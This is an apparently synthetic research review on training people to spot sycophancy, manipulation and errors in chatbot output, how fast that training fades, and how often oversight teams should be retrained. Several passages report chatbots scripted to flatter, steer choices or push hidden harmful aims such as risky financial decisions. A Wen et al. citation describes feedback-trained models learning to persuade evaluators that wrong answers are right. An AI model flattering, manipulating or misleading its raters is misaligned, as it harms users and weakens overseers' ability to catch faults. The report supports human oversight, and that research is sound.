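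## Training people to notice sycophancy, manipulation and errors in AI output

It is uncertain whether training makes people better at judging AI conversation, so there may be little gain to wear off. Most of the experiments tested warnings or live help instead of courses, and the participants were ordinary users, not raters. When researchers did teach people beforehand, the gains were small or hard to measure.

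### What people are supposed to notice

Researchers don't agree on what sycophancy is. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that the term covers agreeing with a user's false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism the user needs. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also applies the term to endorsing a user's actions in a personal conflict and supporting political views the user already holds.

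A course could make raters better at noticing one form of sycophancy and no better at noticing others. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of people's experiences with ChatGPT, users recognised sycophancy partly by its flattering words. That cue helps when a model calls a reckless plan for a café courageous, but not when it gives calm, practical advice about the menu without mentioning the need for a lease. To notice that omission, a rater has to think of what a good adviser would have objected to. A developer should therefore test raters on praise, false agreement and missing criticism separately, since an average score could hide that a course taught them to notice only praise.

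### Warning labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat with one of three messages: that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do this and that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

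The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings made the chatbot seem less objective, by 0.11 standard deviations, and lowered people's trust in it. But the warnings had little effect on how sure people were that they had been in the right (−0.08 and −0.09, neither significant) or on how willing they were to apologise or make amends (0.06 and −0.01).

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, but most of their results fail their own test for that conclusion. They decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and that they would treat a benefit as absent only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out one that large. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for the two warnings include benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20. Of the four results for the sycophancy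 warnings, only the longer warning's effect on making amends passes the test. The longer warning also changed perception only slightly more than influence. It changed perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in being right by 0.09, and it would take a much bigger study to tell those two figures apart.

The warnings probably did little, but they may have helped slightly. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

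Telling users that a chatbot intends to persuade them seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, reports that this disclosure reduces persuasion. Perhaps people can discount an argument once they know the speaker's aim, but like to believe flattery whatever its source. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for, feelings that their labels did not change.

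If that is right, raters have an advantage that doesn't come from training. The flattery is aimed at someone else, so they have no stake in whether, for example, a stranger's café plan is brilliant.

### Teaching people about sycophancy

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested training closer to a course. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations. They ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after.

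All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. Of these, 28 watched a second video with general advice on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for the model agreeing with them and for their own bias, to leave their assumptions out of the prompt, and to ask the model for criticism and evidence.

The sycophancy lesson did not make people's final rankings more accurate or reduce the share of their wrong items that appeared in the model's advice. It did make the model less likely to copy a wrong item into exactly the same position as the user had. The odds of this fell to about a quarter of what the comparison group's results would predict (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). The model's order for wrong items also followed the user's less closely after the training, but the trained group had started out higher on this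 measure, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

Both groups heard about sycophancy in the first video, so the experiment measures only the effect of the extra lesson. It also measures how the model responded rather than whether people noticed sycophancy. Someone could follow the advice on prompts and get a more independent answer, but still be unable to recognise a sycophantic one.

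The results also show why this kind of sycophancy is hard to see. Participants' first rankings contained 2.2 wrong items on average, and each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the model's advice. To notice this, a rater would have to know the right answer or compare the reply with one given to a user who had started from a different view.

Other lessons have reported gains on weaker measures. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment with 274 people, one group played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations. However, people who have just had a lesson may feel more knowledgeable without judging AI output any better. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. Komissarov taught AI literacy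 in a public online course with an AI as co-instructor, but reported it as a case study, which can't show how much students' judgement improved.

Theoretical work also gives reason to doubt that knowing about sycophancy is enough to protect users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. Even this user can become confident of something false after a long conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. According to the trade publication PPC Land, half of the simulated users became deluded when the chatbot always agreed with them, and warning users about sycophancy did not remove the problem.

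A much simpler, invented example shows how this can happen. Maria thinks her business idea is as likely to be good as bad. She believes that a chatbot flatters people half the time and otherwise gives an honest verdict, which is right 70% of the time. The chatbot would then agree with her 85% of the time if the idea is good and 65% of the time if it is bad, so each agreement is weak evidence that the idea is good. If it agrees in ten separate conversations, her confidence should rise from 50% to about 94%. But if this chatbot always agrees, those ten conversations told her nothing. (Ten agreements in a row should also make her suspect that it flatters more often than she thought, which would slow the rise.)

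Maria knew about sycophancy but misjudged how common it is. She could have avoided this mistake by telling the chatbot that she thought the idea was bad and seeing whether it agreed with that too. A course for raters or red-teamers could teach the same check, which doesn't require guessing how often a model flatters.

### Users and outside judges

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether people notice manipulation while they are busy with something else. They had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten of the chatbot's 28 replies to include one of five kinds of manipulation. The chatbot might give an empty compliment, describe one hotel much more warmly than another or claim to remember the smell of bread. Participants could click a flag beside any reply they found manipulative.

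Eighty per cent of them never flagged a scripted reply. They flagged only 4% of the sycophantic ones.

Two of the researchers then judged a random sample of 150 replies without seeing the script. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 replies scripted to be manipulative and in two of the other 99. Treating the script as correct gives a d' of about 3.2, far higher than any that people achieved with phishing emails or fake faces. Of the seven sycophantic replies in the sample, one researcher labelled five as sycophantic and the other six.

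These two judges had helped design the study, so they already knew what to look for. They had written definitions, saw one exchange at a time and had to give a verdict on each. The participants were planning a holiday, and nothing happened if they ignored the flag.

Definitions alone don't seem to explain the difference. Sixty participants read a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation and, minutes later, flagged only about 10% of the scripted replies. Some may have noticed more than they flagged, but when the researchers asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, briefed participants reported about as much as everyone else.

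Encouragingly, raters are more like the two judges than the participants, since they read someone else's conversation and judging it is their job. Where raters only pick the better of two answers, asking them a separate question about each answer, such as whether it flatters or pressures the user, would make their task more like the judges'. On this evidence, that might help more than a longer training course.

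An outsider's advantage probably shrinks when the manipulation is subtler. In Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from a chatbot that chose among 17 manipulative tactics. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect. The judges in the Paris study reached 0.78 on whether a reply was manipulative at all. More categories leave more room to disagree, but the DISARM team had also made its chatbot subtler after people in a pilot study saw through the first version.

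This is a problem for anyone writing seeded items, which need an agreed verdict. Both teams partly avoided it by instructing a model to manipulate in a particular way, so the instruction served as the answer key. Someone still has to check the output, because a model doesn't always follow the instruction. In the Paris study, each judge found no manipulation in six of the 51 scripted replies.

### A briefing beforehand or a warning at the time

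The Paris study is also one of the few that compare instruction in advance with help during the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups read the briefing, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups got no briefing, but whenever a classifier detected manipulation, an animated dog called AI Watchdog barked and they saw a short prompt to reconsider. One of these could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to write a reply before going on.

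| Help | Scripted replies flagged | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning with compulsory reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The differences in flagging fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Only the people who got a live warning they could dismiss made significantly different choices from the unaided group. The difference was clearest for a hotel that the chatbot praised even though it cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the unaided group chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning.

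In the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, both briefed groups followed the chatbot about 12 percentage points less often than the unaided group did. The researchers write in their discussion that the briefed groups went on following it about as often, but their figures suggest otherwise. When the two briefed groups are pooled (60 people), the difference is still 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20. Pooling groups after seeing the results calls for some caution, but here the two results were nearly identical, so it makes more sense than concluding that both briefings failed.

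The same approach weakens the case for live warnings. People followed the chatbot 58.4% of the time across both live-warning groups, compared with 59.7% across both briefed groups. The dismissible warning did best of the four, but its six-point lead over the briefings could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a live warning to a briefing read a few minutes earlier. Employers need to know how a live warning compares with a briefing read three months earlier, which the experiment doesn't show.

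Following the chatbot was not always a mistake, either. In the sycophantic replies, it gave a compliment and then made a suggestion, which people accepted 77% of the time, the highest rate for any of the five kinds of manipulation. But the suggestion may have been a good one. Nobody received the same suggestion without the compliment, so the figure doesn't show that flattery worked.

The study also can't show whether people got better at spotting manipulation or just became more suspicious of the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report how often people accepted suggestions from its honest replies. If the briefing or the barking made people turn down more suggestions of every kind, they would have followed the manipulative ones less often too. The warnings gave them some reason to become suspicious in general. In the group with dismissible warnings, the classifier flagged an average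 of almost nine of the ten replies scripted to be manipulative, but it also gave about four warnings when the script called for no manipulation, nearly a third of its total.

Making people write a reply to each warning did not help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have used up the attention people needed, or led them to justify a choice they had already made, though they measured neither. Because participants could write anything and nobody checked what they remembered later, the result is weak evidence against asking raters to explain their verdicts.

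### Showing people the hidden aim

Smith and colleagues found a larger effect with more detailed help. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot on a subject they felt unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging them towards risky financial decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative, along with a short tutorial. From then on, an interface called DISARM tagged the chatbot's manipulative replies for them. If they clicked on one, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described the aim it might serve.

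People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without this help and 3.3 points with it, a difference of half a standard deviation. People who had the help also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less and were less inclined to act on its advice.

That is a far bigger effect than the warning labels had on people's view of a conflict. DISARM explained particular sentences and revealed the chatbot's goal, while the labels said only that the chatbot might agree too readily. People in the label study were also defending their own behaviour, whereas those in the DISARM study had chosen a subject on which they had no firm opinion. The DISARM study tested all parts of the tool together, so the opening notice may account for much of the effect.

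Suspicion could explain this result too. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so someone who ignored all its advice would count as a complete success. The study could have settled this by having a third group use DISARM with an honest chatbot.

No developer could offer raters this exact help for a real model, because DISARM took the tactic in each reply from a plan the chatbot had written before replying. When Smith and colleagues had a language model try to detect the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with the researchers' own (between 0.01 and 0.11 after correcting for chance). AI Watchdog's classifier also worked from the text and did much better, but it had to find only five kinds of fairly obvious manipulation.

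Smith and colleagues also sorted every message that people with DISARM sent, including those from before the first warning. In about 40% of the messages, people carried on with the conversation. They argued with the content of the advice in 28% and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. People who more often carried on without objecting also moved further towards the chatbot's aim. This may only be because people who already agreed with the chatbot had less to object to.

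Live help doesn't fade as a lesson does, because people don't have to remember anything, but it can become less effective in other ways. Smith and colleagues point out that people get used to repeated warnings and stop reading them. A classifier can also go out of date when models change. AI Watchdog's classifier matched the script 92% of the time when the researchers were choosing which classifier to use, but about 80% of the time in the experiment.

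### Mistakes in text and code

There is less evidence on subtle errors, and much of it describes how people perform without training. Bo et al. (2025) observed 24 people fixing faulty code with an AI assistant, and most did not notice when it was excessively sycophantic. An assistant that accepts a programmer's wrong theory about a bug is both mistaken and sycophantic, so training people to notice one fault may have to cover the other.

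In an experiment by Puppart and Aru, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, a short lesson about AI did not seem to reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

The effort a check takes may matter more than the rater's knowledge. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 731 people, in which AI explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem alone. Recounting the days between two dates takes a rater half a minute. Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim can take half an hour, and a rater with a quota of 60 answers a day won't do it, however well the course explained why it matters. A course on errors should probably concentrate on quick checks, and the developer should allow time for the slow ones.

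Raters' choices can make a model's errors harder to find. Wen et al. (2024) found that models trained with human feedback became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. If raters reward wrong answers that look right, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they miss, and the raters' training will go out of date. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot than those in that study.

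### No test on a later day

None of these results shows how long a gain lasts. Ibrahim and colleagues questioned people straight after the chat. The AI Watchdog and DISARM experiments each took between 30 and 40 minutes, and Koyuturk and colleagues report no later test. Smith and colleagues leave the question of how long the effect lasts to future work. Nobody in either live-help experiment later judged a conversation without the help, so we don't know whether they learned anything they could use alone.

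Because the gains were small, a follow-up study would need many participants. If half of the briefing's 12-point effect on choices remained after a month, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining effect, based on how much people varied in the Paris study. For the same chance of detecting half of the gain in flagging, they would need about 310 per group. Both numbers would be lower if participants judged every reply, as the two researchers did, because each person would then provide much more data.

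A good follow-up study would randomly assign raters to a briefing, live warnings, both or neither. They would then judge new conversations without help, some on the same day and others one or three months later. The AI should be honest in half of the conversations, so that researchers can tell whether raters have become better at spotting problems or just more suspicious.

Developers could also test red-teamers with a method based on the DISARM chatbot. A developer could give a model a hidden aim, ask red-teamers to identify it, and record how many succeed and how many messages they need. Some months later, an untrained group and other red-teamers from the same course could look for a new aim of similar difficulty in an unchanged copy of the model.

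## How long rater training probably lasts

Training faded within days in some of these cases and lasted for months in others. A misinformation game may have lost half its benefit in about five days, while a phishing tutorial took nearly four months to lose half of its benefit. An estimate for AI raters depends on how much of that gap is real and what caused it.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the main cases in which researchers measured a course's benefit soon after it ended and again later. The share retained is the later gain divided by the initial gain. A 95% range, calculated from the uncertainty in both measurements, follows in brackets where the published figures allow it.

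| Training | Length | Practice | Feedback | Measure | Delay | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate message | A few minutes | None | None | Estimate of scientific consensus | 8 days | 52% (28–82%) |
| Climate message | A few minutes | None | None | Estimate of scientific consensus | 29 days | 38% (13–67%) |
| *Bad News* | Under half an hour | Game only | None on ratings | Ratings of misleading posts | 9 days | 31% (0–71%) |
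| *Bad News* | Under half an hour | Game, one test | None on ratings | Ratings of fake headlines | 2 months | 35% |
| *Bad News* | Under half an hour | Game, repeated tests | None on ratings | Ratings of fake headlines | 3 months | 100% |
| Video about one technique | 30 seconds | One test | None | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 29 days | 78% (31% to all) |
| Illustrated list of errors in AI images | Short | One test | None | Fakes detected | 2 weeks | 38% |
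| Phishing tutorial | 3–4 hours | Examples in class | In class | d' | 4 months | 48% (7–97%) |
| Phishing tutorial | 3–4 hours | Examples in class | In class | d' | 12 months | 43% (1–91%) |
| First bias game | About an hour | Exercises, one test | Personal | Biased answers | 8 weeks | 75% |
| First bias game | 80–100 minutes | Exercises | Personal | Bad decisions in a business case | 6–7 weeks | 58% (none to all) |
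| Second bias game | About an hour | Exercises, one test | Personal | Biased answers | 12 weeks | 74% |
| Second bias video | Half an hour | One test | None | Biased answers | 12 weeks | 75% |

The 58% comes from the racing case that Sellier and colleagues gave to business students. Its starting point is the result for students who had played within the previous 11 days.

Some useful studies are missing because they lack one of the two measurements. Barwick and colleagues have no pre-workshop scores for their clinicians. Gray and colleagues found that five minutes of training raised d' for AI faces by 0.42 among typical observers and 0.71 among super-recognisers, but they did not test anyone later.

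The nurses in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* kept training throughout the year, so their results don't show how fast the skill faded between sessions. NOSM reports that about 5% met the CPR standard at the start. That share rose by 53 percentage points with monthly practice and by 10 with yearly practice.

How much of a training effect remains also depends on the units used to measure it. Morewedge and colleagues measured the first bias game's effect as a percentage fall in bias, and 75% of that effect remained. In standard deviations, the effect fell from 1.68 to 1.11, so 66% remained. The half-life is 136 days by the first measure and 94 days by the second.

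### Fitting a curve

The climate message has the best data on the first month. If the loss was exponential, the two follow-ups should give about the same half-life. They give

h = 8 × 0.693 / ln(1/0.52) ≈ 8.5 days

h = 29 × 0.693 / ln(1/0.38) ≈ 21 days

Between day 8 and day 29, the effect shrank even more slowly, with a half-life of about 47 days. A power curve allows for this kind of slowing. With t in days, it is

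r = (1 + t)^−b, so b = ln(1/r) / ln(1 + t)

The 8-day measurement gives b = 0.30 and the 29-day measurement gives b = 0.28. A single curve with b = 0.29 predicts retention of 53% at 8 days and 37% at 29 days, very close to the measured 52% and 38%.

Maertens and colleagues compare the decay to an exponential forgetting curve, meaning that the effect fades fastest soon after the training. They contrast this with an older idea that inoculation needs time to sink in, so its effect grows at first. Their results count against that idea, but the results fit a power curve at least as well as an exponential one.

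The data don't rule out exponential decay either. Given the range for each share, the half-life could be from 4 to 27 days at the first follow-up and from 10 to 51 days at the second. These ranges overlap, so one half-life could fit both. For example, an effect that starts at 0.70 standard deviations and halves every 16 days would be 0.49 on day 8 and 0.20 on day 29. The measured effects were 0.74, 0.38 and 0.28. None of the three is much more than one standard error from the curve, and a test of the overall fit gives a p-value of about 0.11.

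A third possibility is that the effect falls quickly to about 38% and then stays there. The three curves are fairly similar over the first month but very different later. After 90 days, 2% of the effect remains under the exponential curve, 27% under the power curve and 38% under the levelling curve. A rater's employer cares most about the period after the first month, but two follow-ups are too few to tell which curve is right.

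The phishing tutorial has later measurements, but they are even less precise. Retention of 48% at four months implies a half-life of about 115 days, but the range on that figure is 7% to 97%, so the half-life could be as short as a month or longer than eight years. The follow-ups at six, eight and twelve months give half-lives of about 115, 130 and 300 days. A power curve with b = 0.18 would fall from 42% at four months to 35% at twelve, which is well within the error of all four results.

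Half-lives from different studies are also hard to compare, because when forgetting slows over time, a later test gives a longer half-life. Suppose everyone forgot according to the power curve for the climate message. A test after 8 days would give a half-life of 9 days, a test after 29 days would give 20, one after four months would give 61, and one after a year would give 148. Much of the gap between the message's 21 days and the tutorial's 115 could therefore come from when people were tested.

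Some of the gap is probably real. The message's power curve would leave 25% after four months, about half of what Reinheimer and colleagues measured for the tutorial. But 25% is well inside the tutorial's range, so even this difference is uncertain.

Comparing the cases after the same length of time is safer, so the next table estimates how much of each gain was left after 90 days, using both an exponential and a power curve. Each curve starts from the full gain and passes through one later measurement, except that the climate message's power curve uses b = 0.29.

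| Training | Measured at | Half-life | Left at 90 days, exponential | Left at 90 days, power curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, no test on the first day | 9 days | 5 days | 0% | 10% |
| Climate message | 29 days | 21 days | 5% | 27% |
| *Bad News*, one test | 2 months | 40 days | 21% | 32% |
| Video, one test | 29 days | 81 days | 46% | 72% |
| Phishing tutorial | 4 months | 115 days | 58% | 50% |
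| First bias game | 8 weeks | 136 days | 63% | 73% |

The choice of curve changes the estimate for the video by 26 percentage points. It changes the estimates for the tutorial and the bias game less, because people who had that training were tested fairly close to day 90.

### Why some training lasted longer

The best-supported explanation for why some training lasts longer is a test on the first day, which made the difference within a single study by Capewell and colleagues. The 2021 experiments by Maertens and colleagues also support this explanation. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, concludes that such training lasts only with repetition and regular testing, but it relies most on the 2021 experiments for this, so it adds little independent support.

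Testing people on the day of training can't fully explain how long their gains last. The people retested after the phishing tutorial took no test on the day, yet they seem to have kept about half of their gain for four months. People who saw the illustrated list of image errors were tested that day but lost most of their gain in two weeks.

The tutorial was much longer than the list, included worked examples and feedback, and took place at work, so the table can't show which of these differences mattered. In the bias experiments, feedback and practice seemed to raise the starting level more than they slowed the loss. It is also unclear how much time the tutorial spent on phishing, because its three to four hours also covered passwords and general security. Reinheimer and colleagues think the effect might have lasted slightly longer if the tutorial had covered only phishing.

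Narrow lessons may also be easier to remember, as the contrast between the climate message and *Bad News* suggested. The message is a text and *Bad News* is a game, but Maertens and colleagues cite a study by Basol and others in which the effects of texts faded faster than those of games when both taught techniques. Format is therefore less likely to explain why the message's effect lasted longer. The effect could still have lasted longer because the test closely matched the lesson.

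The measures also differ, because the tutorial's d' separates skill from suspicion while the *Bad News* ratings mix them. The bias results may include some benefit from practice, because those experiments had no untrained group.

Dropout could also make some training look better than it was. Maertens and colleagues paid £0.85 for the later session of the text experiment, and 52% of the people due back at 30 days returned. Morewedge and colleagues paid $30, and 81% returned. The people who returned for £0.85 may have been unusually interested in the subject.

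How long training lasts may depend as much on what is taught as on how it is taught. The first bias game kept 91% of its effect on the bias blind spot, 64% on the fundamental attribution error and 53% on confirmation bias, measured in standard deviations. The second kept 90% on anchoring, 70% on representativeness and 49% on projection. In each game, the same people learned about all three biases in one session, so length, feedback and pay can't explain the differences within each game. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a rater could easily remember how to spot flattery and forget how to check a citation, even if the same course taught both.

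### How AI raters differ from the people studied

Most participants in the misinformation experiments had no reason to use the lesson again. Raters judge answers every day, which should make their training last longer, though this depends on the problems they see. In Barwick and colleagues' study, clinicians drifted on the scales for self-harm and thinking problems. The researchers suggest that the clinicians may have seen few children with those problems, or, conversely, that clinicians used to severe cases may underestimate milder ones. Similarly, a rater who rarely sees manipulation may forget how to recognise it, while one who sees gross flattery all day may stop noticing the mild kind.

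Pay could raise or lower the estimate. An employer can require raters to take a test and pay them for the time, which should help the training last. But careful judging takes longer. In one experiment by Gray and colleagues, trained observers took 3.0 seconds to judge a face, compared with 1.6 seconds for untrained ones, and trained super-recognisers took 4.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 for untrained ones. A rater paid per answer has a reason to skip the extra checks even if she remembers them, which would make her training seem to fade faster. The published shares are also probably a little too high for employers, who need results for everyone, including people who would have dropped out of an experiment.

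Training should wear off sooner when raters get little feedback. *Bad News* players kept the effect for three months without feedback on their ratings, but they took proper tests made up largely of fake headlines. Raters should still retain more of a briefing than people who do no rating, though nobody has measured how much more.

The estimate probably needs no adjustment for age. Raters may well be younger than the staff at the German office, 60 per cent of whom were over 50, but Reinheimer and colleagues cite research in which older people learned more slowly than younger people and then forgot at about the same rate.

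A course stops being useful sooner when models change. In an earlier study, super-recognisers did better than chance on StyleGAN2 faces, but when Gray and colleagues tested untrained super-recognisers on StyleGAN3 faces, they did no better than chance. The follow-ups to the phishing, bias and misinformation courses used the same kind of material as the first tests, so they did not measure this loss.

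To include it, multiply the share that raters remember by the share of the lesson that still applies. If they remember 60% and 70% still applies, 42% of the original benefit is left. If both losses are exponential, their rates add up:

1/h = 1/h₁ + 1/h₂

Here h₁ is the half-life of memory and h₂ that of the material. With invented values of 120 and 180 days, the benefit halves every 72 days. (This assumes that people are no more likely to forget the outdated parts of a lesson than the rest. If they are, the loss is smaller.)

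Models trained to please people make this worse. The posts and emails in these experiments didn't adapt to participants' mistakes, but a model trained on raters' choices can learn to produce more of the faults they miss. Raters would also spend their days reading answers shaped to appeal to people like them, which works against training to resist that appeal. Both effects should shorten the estimate, but no one has measured by how much.

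Red-teamers get quicker feedback than raters, so they should remember their training longer, but their material will probably go out of date sooner.

### Estimates for four situations

These figures are estimates based on judgement, not measurements of AI raters. They cover only forgetting and assume that the models' faults stay the same. Each range should contain the true average for perhaps two courses out of three.

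| Situation | Gain left after 1 month | Gain left after 3 months | Half the gain is gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A briefing alone | 0–40% | 0–30% | 2 days to 2 weeks |
| A briefing with a test the same day | 30–80% | 15–50% | 10 days to 3 months |
| Several hours of practice with feedback | 55–90% | 35–70% | 2 to 6 months |
| Daily work with feedback | 80–100% | 70–100% | More than 6 months |

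The estimate for **a briefing alone** assumes that raters read or watch something short and then do little rating. The lower end comes from the video in Capewell and colleagues' study, which had no detectable effect after two days on people who took no earlier test. The upper end comes from the climate message. Most rater briefings cover several faults, as *Bad News* covers several techniques, so the lower half of the range is more likely.

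After **a briefing with a test the same day**, raters could lose half of the gain in about ten days, judging by the illustrated list, or in nearly three months, judging by the 30-second video. The video taught a single technique and many of its viewers dropped out, so the figure for a course with wider aims will probably be nearer the middle of that range. This assumes that the test makes raters apply the lesson to new answers, as the tests in the experiments did, instead of asking them to repeat definitions.

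The estimate for **several hours of practice with feedback** assumes that raters judge both faulty and sound answers during the course and learn which verdicts were right, but get no feedback afterwards. The phishing tutorial's half-life of nearly four months falls in the middle of the range. The upper end comes from the second bias game, and the lower end allows for practice effects in the first. If those effects account for ten percentage points of the first game's later result, as in the earlier example, its half-life falls from 136 days to about 62.

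**Daily work with feedback.** This estimate assumes that raters regularly meet each kind of fault and soon learn the agreed verdict, and that the verdicts don't drift. The stable *Bad News* results and the clinicians who stayed close to the expert scores for three years both support a high figure. The range goes down to 70% because the *Bad News* figure comes only from people who completed every test, and because the clinicians' initial gain is unknown. For faults that raters rarely see, the estimate for several hours of practice is more realistic, however many answers they judge each day.

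## Retraining schedules for oversight teams

Data-labelling firms and regulators publish a fair amount about how people qualify to judge AI systems, but little about when they should requalify. Developers therefore have to set their own schedules. Estimates of how long training lasts are too rough to schedule retraining by the calendar alone, so developers also need to keep measuring how well their raters perform.

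### Current practice in 2026

Data-labelling firms test people when they join. Outlier, the data company Scale AI's platform for people who write and rate AI answers, gives new members 30 to 90 minutes of general onboarding, including skill tests and an identity check, and then separate onboarding for each project. Mindrift's *Show off your skills* describes a similar system, in which every trainer takes a test in their own field before joining a project. Outlier's description of its process gives no interval for requalifying. The platform sets no minimum hours, so raters may return to a project after weeks away.

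*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes checks by experts as the industry's usual way of monitoring raters once they are working. One of the four researchers works at Meta, so the description probably reflects practice at large developers too.

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to have qualified teams evaluate their most capable models. Evaluators can qualify by having a PhD, developing a widely used evaluation method or doing three years of relevant work. They keep these qualifications even if their skills fade, and the code sets no date for rechecking those skills. By contrast, signatories must check at least every six months who has access to an unreleased model's parameters.

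The EU's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to detect anomalies and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Neither provision sets a training interval, and both concern people who supervise a system in use, which most raters don't do. The EU has postponed both until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

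A rule on AI literacy already covers staff and contractors who operate or use AI systems on a company's behalf. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that the rule originally required companies to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but since July 2026 has only required them to "support the development" of it. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, suggests refreshers when AI systems or their uses change, but doesn't suggest a fixed interval.

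None of these documents shows how often AI laboratories or government testers retrain their own staff, who may well follow internal rules.

Airport security has much more detailed rules for a similar job. They appear in the UK version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). People who inspect X-ray images of bags must do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, or train on the job with fake threats that appear in their ordinary work. Their employer evaluates each of them every six months and uses the results to plan further training. They must also requalify at least every three years. Many other security staff must retrain before returning to duty if they haven't used a skill for more than six months, and must learn about new threats promptly. (The European Commission changed some of the EU's own certification rules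 in 2025.)

These intervals may be based on custom, like those in clinical trials. But the rules base retraining on measured performance, time away and new threats as well as the calendar, and an AI developer could copy that combination.

### What the calendar can tell a developer

If a training gain halves every h days, the share left after t days is 2^(−t/h). Suppose a developer wants to keep this share at or above some minimum, q. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the longest acceptable interval between refreshers:

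t = h log₂(1/q)

For q = 0.7, the interval is about half of the half-life. The estimates in the previous section include half-lives of 8.5, 21 and 115 days, which give intervals of about 4, 11 and 59 days. A developer would therefore need 83, 34 or 6 refreshers a year, depending on the half-life.

The 4-day and 11-day intervals come from the same climate message, tested at different delays. The 59-day interval, from the German phishing tutorial, is no more certain. It could be anything from two weeks to four years because the range for the tutorial's half-life is so wide. A power curve also fits the tutorial's results, and it falls to 70% after six days.

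The choice of q depends on a judgement of how much a missed fault matters. If every refresher restores the whole gain, raters keep on average (1 − q)/ln(1/q) of it between sessions, which is 84% for q = 0.7 and 72% for q = 0.5. Using q = 0.5 requires about half as many refreshers, so it may be good enough for work in which a missed fault does little harm.

The formula also leaves out drift and changes in the model. It assumes that people forget as quickly after their fifth refresher as after the original course, which is probably too pessimistic.

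### Why the intervals can lengthen

In *Spacing Effects in Learning* (2008), Cepeda, Vul and colleagues taught facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. Lengthening the gap improved final scores up to a point and then made them worse. People who review too early still remember the material and gain little, while people who wait too long have to relearn much of it.

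In one experiment, the best gap between first learning facts and reviewing them depended on how long people had to remember them. When the test came a week after the review, the best gap was 20–40% of that time, or about one and a half to three days. When the test came a year after the review, it was 5–10%, or about 18 to 36 days. A booster about ten days after training is therefore a reasonable choice for raters who will need the skill over the next few months. This is only a rough guide, because people in the experiment learned facts, while raters have to judge answers they have never seen.

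People usually forget something more slowly after they successfully recall it, so the next interval between refreshers can be longer without the retained share falling below q. Suppose the half-life is 20 days after the course and doubles with each successful refresher. With q = 0.7, the intervals are about 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 days, so raters need five refreshers in the first year. With a fixed ten-day interval, they would need about 35.

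The doubling is an assumption that Cepeda and colleagues can't confirm, because their participants had only one review. Raters will also differ, as the nursing students did when software set their CPR sessions individually. A developer should therefore lengthen the interval only for raters who still do well at the next session.

### Fake threats in real luggage

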